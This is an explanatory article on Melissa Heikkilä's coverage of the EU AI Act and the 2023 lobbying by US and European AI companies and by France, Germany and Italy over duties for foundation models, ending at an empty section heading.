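# Melissa Heikkilä's 2023 reporting on lobbying over foundation models in the EU AI Act

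## Heikkilä's coverage and the law she followed

Melissa Heikkilä is a journalist who covered the European Union's AI Act from a leaked draft in 2021 to its approval in 2024. The act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. For much of 2023, the institutions that make EU law disagreed about whether the act should place duties on companies that build foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. GPT-4, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, was the best-known example that year. The final law uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model for roughly the same thing. American and European companies lobbied hard over the proposed duties while Heikkilä was writing about AI for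 MIT Technology Review and its weekly newsletter, The Algorithm.

She had covered the law before taking that job. On 19 March 2024, in an issue of The Algorithm titled "The AI Act is done. Here's what will (and won't) change", she wrote that she had been the first reporter to get hold of an early draft in 2021 and had followed the "lobbying circus" ever since. She was then working at Politico, where *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (Heikkilä, 2021) described the draft on 14 April 2021, a week before the Commission unveiled its official version. The Commission wanted to ban some uses of AI and to keep others off the EU market unless they met its standards. Companies that broke the rules would risk fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover.

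Her claim to have reported the leak first holds up. Verdict, a business technology site, credited Politico that same week with breaking the news. Members of the European Parliament were already complaining that the draft did too little, and some wanted a complete ban on facial recognition in public spaces. That early dispute was about how people might use AI. By 2023 the dispute had moved to who should be responsible for the underlying models, and the Commission had not written its draft with that question in mind.

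### A law about uses

The Commission sorted AI systems by what they are for. Its draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, as an "unacceptable" risk. Systems used in areas that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or policing, were classed as high-risk. A company that sells one must manage its risks, train it on good data, document how it works and make sure that a human can oversee it. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the only duty was to tell people that they were dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into none of these groups. When the negotiations ended, Heikkilä (2023) wrote in *Five things you need to know about the EU’s new AI Act* that spam filters and recommender systems get "a free pass".

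The scheme distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The level of risk depends on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use for which the provider offers it. A program sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, while much the same software sold for sorting a company's incoming mail might carry no duties.

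A foundation model has either no intended purpose of this kind or thousands of them. Suppose a small firm builds a program for screening CVs on top of a model that it rents from a large AI laboratory. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must vouch for the quality of training data that it has never seen. The laboratory chose the data and could answer questions about it, but it has not sold anyone a hiring tool, and the Commission's draft placed no obligations on it. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) pointed out that the draft had no rules for foundation models. Treating the laboratory as the provider of a high-risk system would not have worked well either, because it would have had to assess the dangers of its model in every school, hospital and police station that might one day use it.

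Some dangers also do not come from any one use, so no list of sensitive uses can cover them. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a study in Internet Policy Review, includes among them the concentration of power in the few companies with the money and expertise to build general-purpose models.

Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) argues that ChatGPT did not make the Act obsolete overnight, because the institutions rewrote the bill during the negotiations and gave general-purpose AI its own rules. The dates lend this some support. Parliament was debating general-purpose AI as early as the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying. ChatGPT greatly intensified the debate,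 and Parliament settled on separate duties for foundation models the spring after its release.

### Why the last stage is hard to report

Only the Commission can propose an EU law, but the European Parliament and the Council must both agree on it. Citizens elect the Parliament, and the governments of the member states negotiate and vote in the Council. Each body works out its own version of the bill. Small teams from both then meet with the Commission in closed negotiations, called trilogues, to agree on a single text.

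Parliament sent two lead negotiators to the AI Act trilogues, the Italian Brando Benifei and the Romanian Dragoș Tudorache. Spain spoke for the governments because it held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023. Negotiators in a trilogue work from a table with four columns. The first three contain each institution's version, and the fourth, empty at the start, is for the compromise. Officials fill in the easier lines at technical meetings and leave the rest to the politicians. When the fourth column is full, Parliament and the Council each vote on the result, and they rarely reopen it.

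None of this happens in public, and Corporate Europe Observatory called the trilogues the "final, secretive stages" of the process. Emilio De Capitani won a case against Parliament in 2018, when the EU's General Court ruled that Parliament may not withhold the fourth column as a general rule. But someone has to request it, and the deal may be done before the answer arrives. If a company persuades a government to change its position during these months, that country's voters may see only the change. The reason comes out through a leak, a talkative negotiator, or documents released years later. So it matters which reporters followed the AI Act trilogues and what each of them could show.

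### From the proposal to the deal

The main dates are these:

- 21 April 2021: The Commission publishes its proposal. The maximum fine is now €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide turnover, more than in the draft that Heikkilä had seen a week earlier.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 6 December 2022: The Council adopts its position. Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose AI, but the governments leave it to the Commission to work out later how. Corporate Europe Observatory links this outcome to a push by large technology companies to shift responsibility onto the businesses that use their models.
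- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position, with duties for the makers of foundation models. The rise of generative AI had forced lawmakers "to scramble to modernize" the bill, wrote Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch*.
- 9 November 2023: The talks stall over foundation models at a meeting of a technical committee of the Council, as the law firm Taylor Wessing recounts in *AI Act at risk* (2023).
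- 8–9 December 2023: Negotiators for Parliament and the Council strike a deal overnight, as World Finance's *The global race for AI regulation* describes.

Parliament's vote in June set the terms of the fight that followed. Its text defined a foundation model by three features: its maker trains it on broad data at scale, designs it for generality of output, and makes it adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A new Article 28b then listed what the provider of such a model owed, whatever the model's eventual use. Before putting it on the market, the provider had to:

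- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that it could not remove;
- train only on datasets under proper data governance, which included checking whether the sources were suitable and looking for bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them, for instance with independent experts;
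- follow standards for cutting energy use and waste, and make it possible to measure what the model consumes;
- write technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that companies building on the model could meet their own duties;
- set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance;
- register the model in an EU database.

The provider also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Where the model was meant for generating text, images, audio or video, Article 28b added further duties:

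- tell people that they are interacting with an AI system;
- build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

The item on copyright answered a practical complaint. EU law lets companies mine works for data unless the owners opt out. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* explains that this opt-out depends heavily on whether developers make their training datasets public. An author who does not know what went into a model cannot tell whether its developer respected her refusal.

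Article 28b had no size threshold, so it covered a small developer's model as well as GPT-4. It applied equally to models that companies sold, rented out over the internet or gave away under an open-source licence. The main burden was on whoever trained the model. A developer who added a feature by calling someone else's model would "probably be fine" if the original maker had complied, according to a close reading of the text on the blog Software Crisis. This partly solved the problem for the small firm with the CV program. Its product would still count as high-risk, but the laboratory would have to give it the documentation it needed.

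So a company that trained foundation models had good reason to care about Article 28b, because it would bear the new costs itself and could no longer pass the whole burden to its customers.

### What Heikkilä published

By May 2022 Heikkilä was writing for MIT Technology Review, where her 13 May guide, "A quick guide to the most important AI law you've never heard of", introduced the Act to readers outside Brussels. She described wrongful arrests, incorrect grades and financial ruin caused by decisions that people had handed to machines, and noted that women, marginalized groups and people of color often suffered most. The Commission designed the bill to address these harms, and Heikkilä presented it as a set of extra checks on high-risk uses. She also warned that EU lawmaking can be "complicated and opaque".

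Eight months later, Heikkilä turned to image generators and chatbots in her MIT Technology Review newsletter of 10 January, *The EU wants to regulate your favorite AI tools* (2023). Two other outlets retold it within days. PetaPixel's *EU Plans to Regulate AI Image Generators* (2023) said that companies guarded their models fiercely and that the Act would force them to be more open about how they had built them, or face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Leow (2023), in *European Union To Start Moderating AI Generators With New Laws This Year*, took the same message from the newsletter and used the EU's term "general-purpose" for models with more than one use.

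The most useful part of the January newsletter seems to be a distinction that Heikkilä took from Alex Engler, who studied AI governance at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Engler thought two sets of problems with generative models needed different remedies. One is harmful output, such as hate speech or nonconsensual pornography. The other is bias that arises when a company uses a model in hiring or to review legal documents. The first draft of the Act covered biased hiring, because hiring was on its list of high-risk uses. It did much less about harmful output, which the maker of the model is best placed to prevent. PetaPixel reported that Engler suggested limiting what generative models can produce and monitoring their output for abuse. Parliament partly did this in June with the safeguards in Article 28b.

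Neither retelling mentions lobbying. PetaPixel cites a survey in which 73 percent of respondents expected the Act to make European AI firms less competitive, but it took that figure from Science Business, not from Heikkilä. The retellings also disagree on the timetable. PetaPixel expected the law in the spring of 2023 and Leow expected it in the second half of the year, but both dates were too early.

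In May 2023, a few weeks before Parliament voted, Heikkilä compared six international attempts to regulate AI and scored each for its influence. *A quick guide to six ways we can regulate AI*, the MIT Technology Review newsletter that promoted the piece, described a sudden enthusiasm for rules. Technology executives, US senators and G7 leaders were all publicly calling for international standards and stronger guardrails, but other people uncovered what the executives' companies were asking for in private.

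Heikkilä's newsletter of 11 December 2023, two days after the deal, finally mentioned lobbying in its first lines. She wrote that agreement had come after "months of lobbying and political arm-wrestling" and nearly 40 hours of final talks, but did not say who had lobbied whom. She referred readers to a piece by her colleague Tate Ryan-Mosley on the difficulty of getting every EU country to agree. The accompanying article, MIT Technology Review's *Five things you need to know about the EU’s new AI Act*, described an intense debate over which models to regulate and whether regulation would "kill innovation". A week later, in *Four trends that changed AI in 2023*, Heikkilä (2023) described a year of "intense policy debates about AI doom" and found some hope in the new tools and policies for holding powerful companies to account. The magazine's January 2024 outlook, *What’s next for AI regulation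 in 2024?*, which the Boston Global Forum reposted, dealt mainly with what would come next.

Heikkilä's December newsletter does not name Mistral or Aleph Alpha, the French and German model makers at the center of the autumn's dispute, and neither does any other known 2023 article of hers. Other outlets named them while the talks were still stuck, including Fortune (2023) on 27 November. Heikkilä broke the story of the 2021 draft, explained the law to a wide readership for years, and told her readers that companies were lobbying over it. But her known 2023 articles do not trace that lobbying to particular meetings, letters or position papers. Most of the detailed evidence comes from other reporters, Corporate Europe Observatory and papers that public bodies later released, so it would be wrong to credit her with exposing the lobbying over foundation models.

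The phrase "lobbying circus" in Heikkilä's March 2024 newsletter is her own judgment. It carries some weight because she had followed the law for three years.

She came closer to first-hand testimony the next month. For *A conversation with Dragoș Tudorache, the politician behind the AI Act* (Heikkilä, 2024), dated 8 April, she met Parliament's negotiator outside Brussels, after he had spent the day hosting a conference on AI, defense and geopolitics. Tudorache, a liberal and former interior minister of Romania, looked back on the lobbying by companies and on "flip-flopping" by some of the larger member states. Unlike most of Heikkilä's other sources, he had been in the closed meetings. But he had been there to negotiate for Parliament, and the governments he bargained against would probably not have called a change of position "flip-flopping".

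## The US companies: regulate uses, not models

Large US technology companies were objecting to rules on general-purpose models more than a year before Parliament voted for Article 28b. They wanted the AI Act to regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI argued this to EU officials in 2022, and Meta sent governments its own detailed amendments in 2023.

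This argument is a serious one, though the companies had an obvious interest in making it. The same language model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The danger depends largely on things the model's maker does not know, such as how much weight an employer gives to the ranking and whether a person checks it. The firm that builds the hiring product knows these things or can find out. It also chose to enter a sensitive market and earns money there. If the high-risk rules applied to the model's maker, it would have to meet them even when the model was used to write poems.

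The argument also fits the Commission's focus on intended purpose, which goes back to a February 2020 White Paper quoted in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023). In a paper sent to the Commission in July 2022, Google called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral" and therefore not high-risk in themselves.

Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, agreed that the law and the technology did not match. She told Perrigo (2023), in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, that large language models "don't have an inherent use case" and that even their creators do not know everything they can do. That makes it hard for a maker to vouch for its model, and at least as hard for the maker's customers.

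### Who would owe what for a hiring tool

Suppose the small firm from the earlier example, which builds a CV-screening program on a rented model, sells the program to a supermarket chain. Under both the companies' proposal and Parliament's text, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and the supermarket is its deployer. The two differ mainly in what they require of the model maker.

| | The companies' proposal (2022) | Parliament's text (June 2023) |
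|---|---|---|
| Model maker | No high-risk duties; gives its customer whatever help their contract provides for | The duties in Article 28b, plus the documentation, information and technical access that the small firm needs in order to comply |
| Small firm | All the duties of a high-risk provider | The same duties, with a right to the maker's help and protection against unfair contract terms |
| Supermarket | The duties of a deployer | The duties of a deployer, which Parliament made heavier |

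Under Parliament's version, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the small firm and its suppliers would have to set out in a written agreement what information and access the firm would get, though the maker could protect its trade secrets. A clause imposed by the maker would not bind a small firm if it excluded the maker's liability for gross negligence or gave the maker the sole right to decide whether its documentation was good enough. The supermarket would have to assess the program's likely effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, assign competent staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it was using the program on them.

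The small firm could test a good deal without help. It could run pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. If women scored lower for warehouse jobs, it could reword its instructions to the model or correct the scores afterwards. But it could not retrain the underlying model, or tell whether the fault came from the training data, which it has never seen. It also would not know which groups the maker had tested for bias, so it would have to guess what to try next. Its results might go out of date quickly too, since OpenAI told EU officials that it changed its systems "on a frequent, ongoing basis".

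OpenAI's own rules would probably have blocked this product in 2022. In its paper to EU officials, OpenAI wrote that it would not support using GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support a tool that drafted job advertisements for a person to review. OpenAI could enforce such rules because customers reached GPT-3 through its servers, where it reviewed sign-ups and looked more closely at proposed uses in fields such as law, medicine and finance. A maker that vets its customers this way knows more about the context than the companies argued, but it loses most of that control if it gives the model away for others to run.

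### What Google, Microsoft and Meta asked for

Much of the evidence comes from two reports that Corporate Europe Observatory published in February and November 2023. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and chose which lines to quote. But it obtained the companies' papers through freedom of information requests and published the November set in full, so anyone can check its quotations. Its conclusions about what the lobbying achieved warrant more caution.

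Google made its case in public first, at a Politico event it sponsored in April 2022. Its vice president Marian Croak argued there that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules. Benifei also appeared at the event. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, the Observatory's February report, Schyns (2023) found the same position in Google's private papers. Google told the Commission that providers of such models would find the rules on data, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

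That autumn, Microsoft co-signed an industry letter to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council. The signatories saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, arguing that a provider that does not know a tool's purpose cannot comply with rules that depend on it. BSA, a software lobby that Microsoft founded, went further in *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022), which urged lawmakers, on behalf of ten industry associations, to keep general-purpose AI out of the act altogether. The US government sent the Czech presidency an informal paper warning that risk-management duties for all providers of general-purpose AI would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible.

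BSA argued that rules would hurt small developers as well as large ones. Groups representing small firms disagreed about this. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in his network to sign BSA's letter. The Alliance advised them not to, because exempting the model makers would leave small firms with the duties. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, did sign. It said that it forms its positions with its members and that the proposed duties would also cover many European start-ups.

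After Parliament's vote in June 2023, the companies' requests became more specific. Through requests to the Swedish government, Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that the companies had sent to EU governments during the trilogues. Microsoft now welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach" but wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only for high-risk uses of them.

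All three companies objected to publishing information about copyrighted training material. Microsoft called the requirement "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta thought the act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. They also resisted reporting on the environmental impact of their models. These objections have little to do with whether risk comes from the model or its use, because a company knows what data it trained its model on and how much electricity it used, whatever its customers do with the model.

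Meta made the longest contribution, sending governments a 134-page table modeled on the negotiators' own. The fourth column was headed "Meta's suggestion", and the table gave reasons for rewording dozens of articles. A government official could have copied a line directly into a negotiating paper. The table is good evidence of how much staff time Meta could devote to the act, but the Observatory does not trace any of the wording into the final law.

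By October 2023 the companies no longer fully agreed. The negotiators were considering a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Microsoft told governments that the act should cover only the most capable category. Its paper was dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, which suggests that someone close to the talks had told Microsoft about it. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. It compared the approach to regulating how a factory builds a car, and said it would be better to crash-test the car. The comparison does not help Google much, because carmakers have to get their cars through crash tests, not the taxi firms that buy them.

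### OpenAI in public and in private

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent much of May and June 2023 touring world capitals and calling for global regulation of AI. On 16 May he asked the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke their licenses.

On 20 June, six days after Parliament's vote, Time magazine published a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that the company had asked for changes that would lighten its burden. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI had written. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text that people could mistake for human writing, because it thought the act's labeling rules were enough.

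Some of OpenAI's other points were reasonable. A draft in the Council would have exempted a model maker that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI pointed out that a company that searched for misuse would find some and lose its exemption, while one that "turn[ed] a blind eye" would keep it. OpenAI proposed instead to exempt makers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked regularly for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. Makers would then have taken on some duties for the model itself, but only in return for avoiding heavier ones.

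OpenAI also wanted to make safety updates to a high-risk system without a new official assessment each time. It conceded in a footnote that, as a provider of general-purpose systems, it might not need such assessments. It asked lawmakers to narrow the high-risk categories for hiring and education to exclude software for drafting job advertisements or exam questions, but it accepted that AI should count as high-risk when an employer relies on it to decide whom to hire.

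Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read the paper for Time and summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the overview, that the bill had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It also told Time that it had backed the late addition of foundation models as a separate category.

The public and private positions do differ, but less starkly than Time's headline suggests. The paper was eight months old when Altman spoke to Congress, and it predated ChatGPT. A company can also want licenses for very powerful future systems and still think that GPT-3 is not dangerous enough for the strictest rules. The license proposal is harder to reconcile with the principle that risk lies in the use, because it would regulate the model itself. In the same month as his testimony, Altman told reporters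 in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the act, though he soon took this back.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, told Time that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Parliament did leave out the amendment the company had opposed. But Google, Microsoft and several groups of center-right lawmakers also wanted to spare general-purpose AI from the full high-risk rules, so it is impossible to say how much OpenAI's seven-page document influenced the outcome.

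### What the meeting figures can show

In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 66 percent of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had held that year were with corporate interests. For high-level Commission officials, the figure was 86 percent.

The first figure is 185 of 277 meetings, and the second is 84 of 97. For Parliament, the transparency project Parltrack collected records of the meetings that MEPs had published by 12 October 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory counted a meeting if its listed title or subject mentioned AI or a similar phrase in any language, then sorted the lobbyists by type. "Industry" covers trade associations and all kinds of companies. In the Observatory's earlier count, up to January 2023, the German manufacturers Siemens and Bosch were among the ten most frequent visitors. The figures cover AI in general, so a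 meeting about facial recognition counts the same as one about foundation models.

The figures leave out many meetings. Only the MEPs who lead on a bill for Parliament or for their political group have to report theirs, and Schyns found that some did so only after the Observatory contacted them. Assistants report nothing, although one told her that lobbyists often have more success with them than with MEPs, since assistants do much of the drafting. National diplomats do not have to declare their meetings either, so the figures exclude the Council, where the dispute over foundation models peaked.

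The meeting figures are better evidence of unequal access than of influence. Google alone had ten meetings on AI with commissioners and their closest staff in 2023, while all civil society groups together had twelve. The figures cannot show whether lobbying influenced Parliament. March 2023 was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. That month Benifei and Tudorache proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and Parliament later settled for lighter duties, which fits the Observatory's view that the lobbying worked. But 225 of the 277 meetings took place before the June vote, and Parliament still adopted Article 28b, which the companies then tried to weaken.

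### The case for duties on the maker

In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues answered the companies in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, arguing that some faults are in the model before anyone applies it. Models can repeat the prejudices in their training data, or reproduce phone numbers and medical documents memorized from it. Every product built on the model inherits these faults, and the firms that build the products usually cannot inspect the data or see where the maker's tests fell short. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that helped lead the work, announced more than 50 signatories.

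On this view, the companies' proposal exempts the party best able to fix the problem. The maker chose the data, has the money for testing, and profits from each product built on its model. Gebru and colleagues were especially worried about the exemption for makers that rule out high-risk uses in their instructions. In the hiring example, the laboratory could print "not for recruitment" in its documentation and leave the small firm to answer for faults the firm did not cause. The researchers compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which hardly anyone understands.

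The companies could reply that nobody knows how to certify a model for every purpose. The researchers partly concede this, writing that language models have "very few agreed-upon evaluation strategies", and warn lawmakers against narrow tests that would turn the duty into box-ticking. The supermarket might also learn little about how the program ranks its own applicants from a low score for bias on a general test. The small firm has to run that test in any case.

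The companies could add that a contract can provide the information the small firm needs, and that fixed legal duties would burden new model makers most, a point European start-ups soon made. The first reply is weak because a small firm has little power to bargain with Google or Microsoft, and a Stanford University study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that model providers "rarely disclose adequate information" about their data and computing power. The worry about new model makers is more serious, because Article 28b had no size threshold.

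The companies' best argument therefore works against only part of Article 28b. A company can document its training data, measure its energy use and answer its customers' questions without knowing what they will build. Identifying a model's foreseeable risks to health, democracy and the rule of law is much harder, because those risks depend heavily on who uses the model and for what.

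## Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the governments that took up their case

Mistral AI is a Paris company that makes language models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, testified under oath that he and two colleagues founded it on 28 April 2023 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026), less than seven weeks before Parliament voted for Article 28b. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was its closest German counterpart. Both companies agreed with Google and Microsoft that the law should regulate uses. Unlike the American firms, they could also argue that the costs of Parliament's rules would crush young European companies like themselves.

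People on both sides often treated these arguments as one, though the arguments support different laws. If the law should leave models alone because they are just tools, then GPT-4 should be exempt too. Exempting only small firms is enough if the problem is the cost to them.

### Engines and programming languages

Mensch argued from principle in a statement that Willison (2023), a software developer, reproduced on his blog on 16 November. He wrote that a foundation model is the engine behind some AI applications, and that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He said that lawmakers do not regulate the programming language C even though people can write malware in it, and that they instead ban the malware and strengthen the networks. He considered a language model a more abstract way of programming a computer, and saw nothing in its behavior that called for different treatment.

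He had already applied this view to Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, which came out that autumn without any moderation. It would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT and its main competitors refused to do. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) quotes Mensch telling an audience in October, "It was not a mistake." He thought the safest method was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it in what to refuse. In his view, "the application maker" was responsible for safe distribution, while companies like Mistral should supply tools for adding safeguards.

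That division of labor makes sense when a business builds a customer-service chatbot on Mistral 7B. The business knows its customers and can decide what the chatbot should refuse. It makes much less sense when someone downloads the model to ask about bombs, because then there is no application maker in between. The comparison with C also fails here. A C compiler turns a programmer's instructions into machine code, but it cannot explain to a beginner how to make a bomb. The EU does regulate some engines separately. A diesel engine for a digger has to meet emission limits whatever machine the buyer puts it in.

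Aleph Alpha told the German government much the same thing. In lobbying papers that the campaign group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should cover applications of AI models and not the models themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) summarized the papers in "Trojan horses", a report it published shortly before Parliament's final vote in March 2024. The report drew on research by LobbyControl in Germany and by another watchdog, the Observatoire des Multinationales, in France.

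### The cost to young companies

Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, was the best-known advocate of the cost argument. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. According to a November 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, O wrote that the bill's provisions on foundation models were "counterproductive" and in effect prohibited European large language models from emerging. Mistral made only large language models, so he was in effect claiming that the Act could put the company out of business.

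Mistral had sounded calmer in July, when, according to The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023), it said it intended to comply fully with the coming Act and to use only publicly available data. The newspaper suggested that regulation might set the company apart from its American rivals.

By then O had already helped organize an open letter, signed by about 150 European companies in June 2023. They warned that the bill would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty" and that Parliament's rules would expose companies developing and using foundation models to "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". O's fellow initiators were René Obermann, chairman of Airbus's board, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture capital fund La Famiglia. Both start-ups and large manufacturers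 backed the letter. The manufacturers expected to build products on these models and feared a "critical productivity gap" with the United States.

Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts O's position in 2023 with his statement as a minister, at a technology conference in New York in 2022, that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept a different framework in Europe from the American one if necessary. O rejected the charge of inconsistency in May 2026, when he testified under oath to an inquiry by the lower house of the French parliament. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he said his positions had not changed at all. He said he still supported strict rules for risky uses, including products for children, which his new company makes, and objected only to regulating the technology itself.

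This is a fair defense, because in 2022 the bill still mainly covered uses of AI. But O also testified that the provisions he objected to had entered the text in September 2023. That cannot be quite right, because the signatories of the letter he initiated were already complaining about rules for foundation models in June.

### From the companies to the governments

Mistral had only 22 employees but very good access to policymakers. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital policy department, just over two months after the company was founded. President Macron invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. Mensch and O also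 sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI with representatives of Meta and Google. Over the summer Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels with O in charge, as Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported.

French senators criticized O's move from government to Mistral. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred him, after he left office, from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. In November 2023, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told O on X that former officeholders should stay out of political activity related to their old portfolios. Meyer (2023) reported the exchange for Fortune in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* and described O as a close ally of Macron.

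In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire government at the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, a government guesthouse near Berlin. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that the company first entered Germany's lobby register that month. For 2023 it declared between €30,001 and €40,000 in lobbying costs and lobbying work equal to about a third of one full-time post, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). By comparison, the technology sector as a whole was spending €113 million a year on lobbying the EU, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

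In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI. Habeck said afterwards that Europe needed "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI", and stressed that the Act should be based on risk. Corporate Europe Observatory thought he sounded like an industry spokesman.

The Observatory concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Their access is well documented, and the German government did adopt the argument in Aleph Alpha's papers. But both governments had their own reasons to listen. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, had invested in Mistral's first funding round. In April 2023, before most of these meetings, an internal memo in Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because AI was getting so much press coverage. Google and Microsoft were also making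 the case to the governments for regulating uses. The record supports the view that the two start-ups gave politicians a national reason to take up an argument already in circulation, but it does not show what France and Germany would have done without them.

### The November deadlock

Spain, which negotiated for the governments, had been working on a tiered approach. Developers of all foundation models would have to disclose information about a model's architecture, training and results on standard tests, and respect copyright holders' decisions to opt out of data mining. Independent auditors would also regularly check "very capable" models, which negotiators would identify by computing power or the amount of training data, according to Hogan Lovells' *Digital Transformation Newsletter* (2023). Developers would have to red-team these models before release, which means attacking their own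 model to find its weaknesses.

Davies reported for Euronews, in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, that the negotiators seemed to have a consensus by the end of October. That consensus collapsed on 9 November in the Council's telecommunications working party, where speakers opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Taylor Wessing attributed the setback to a "sudden U-turn" by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from national AI companies.

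This was probably the "flip-flopping" that Tudorache later complained about to Heikkilä. His remark is the main thing her known articles add to the story of the deadlock.

The German business federation BDI and its French counterpart MEDEF backed the governments of France, Germany and Italy. On 17 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on a letter in which the two federations told negotiators that they opposed two tiers of rules. The next day, the three governments circulated a joint paper, which Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) and the EU policy news site Euractiv (2023) reported on that weekend.

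The paper itself, France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), is only two pages long. The governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, but not for the models underneath, such as GPT-4. For models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory element was the model card, a document that every developer would have to make available, explaining how its model works and what it can and cannot do. The governments gave examples of what a card might contain:

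- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model;
- the intended use and the model's likely limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- the results of red-teaming for security.

A new AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies would be able to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public.

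The paper proposed no sanctions at first. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, wrote in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* that penalties could follow only after repeated breaches, but the paper was more lenient. An observation period would have to pass, and others would have to observe and report repeated breaches of the transparency rules that the developer had left uncorrected. The EU would then analyze the failures and assess the likely impact of penalties. Only then could it create a system of sanctions, so a developer that ignored the code from the first day would have had little to fear for years.

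In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis dismissed the proposal as lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions. He overstated this, since the governance body could have checked the model cards and the proposal left room for sanctions later. But he was right to ask how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it.

### The opposing case

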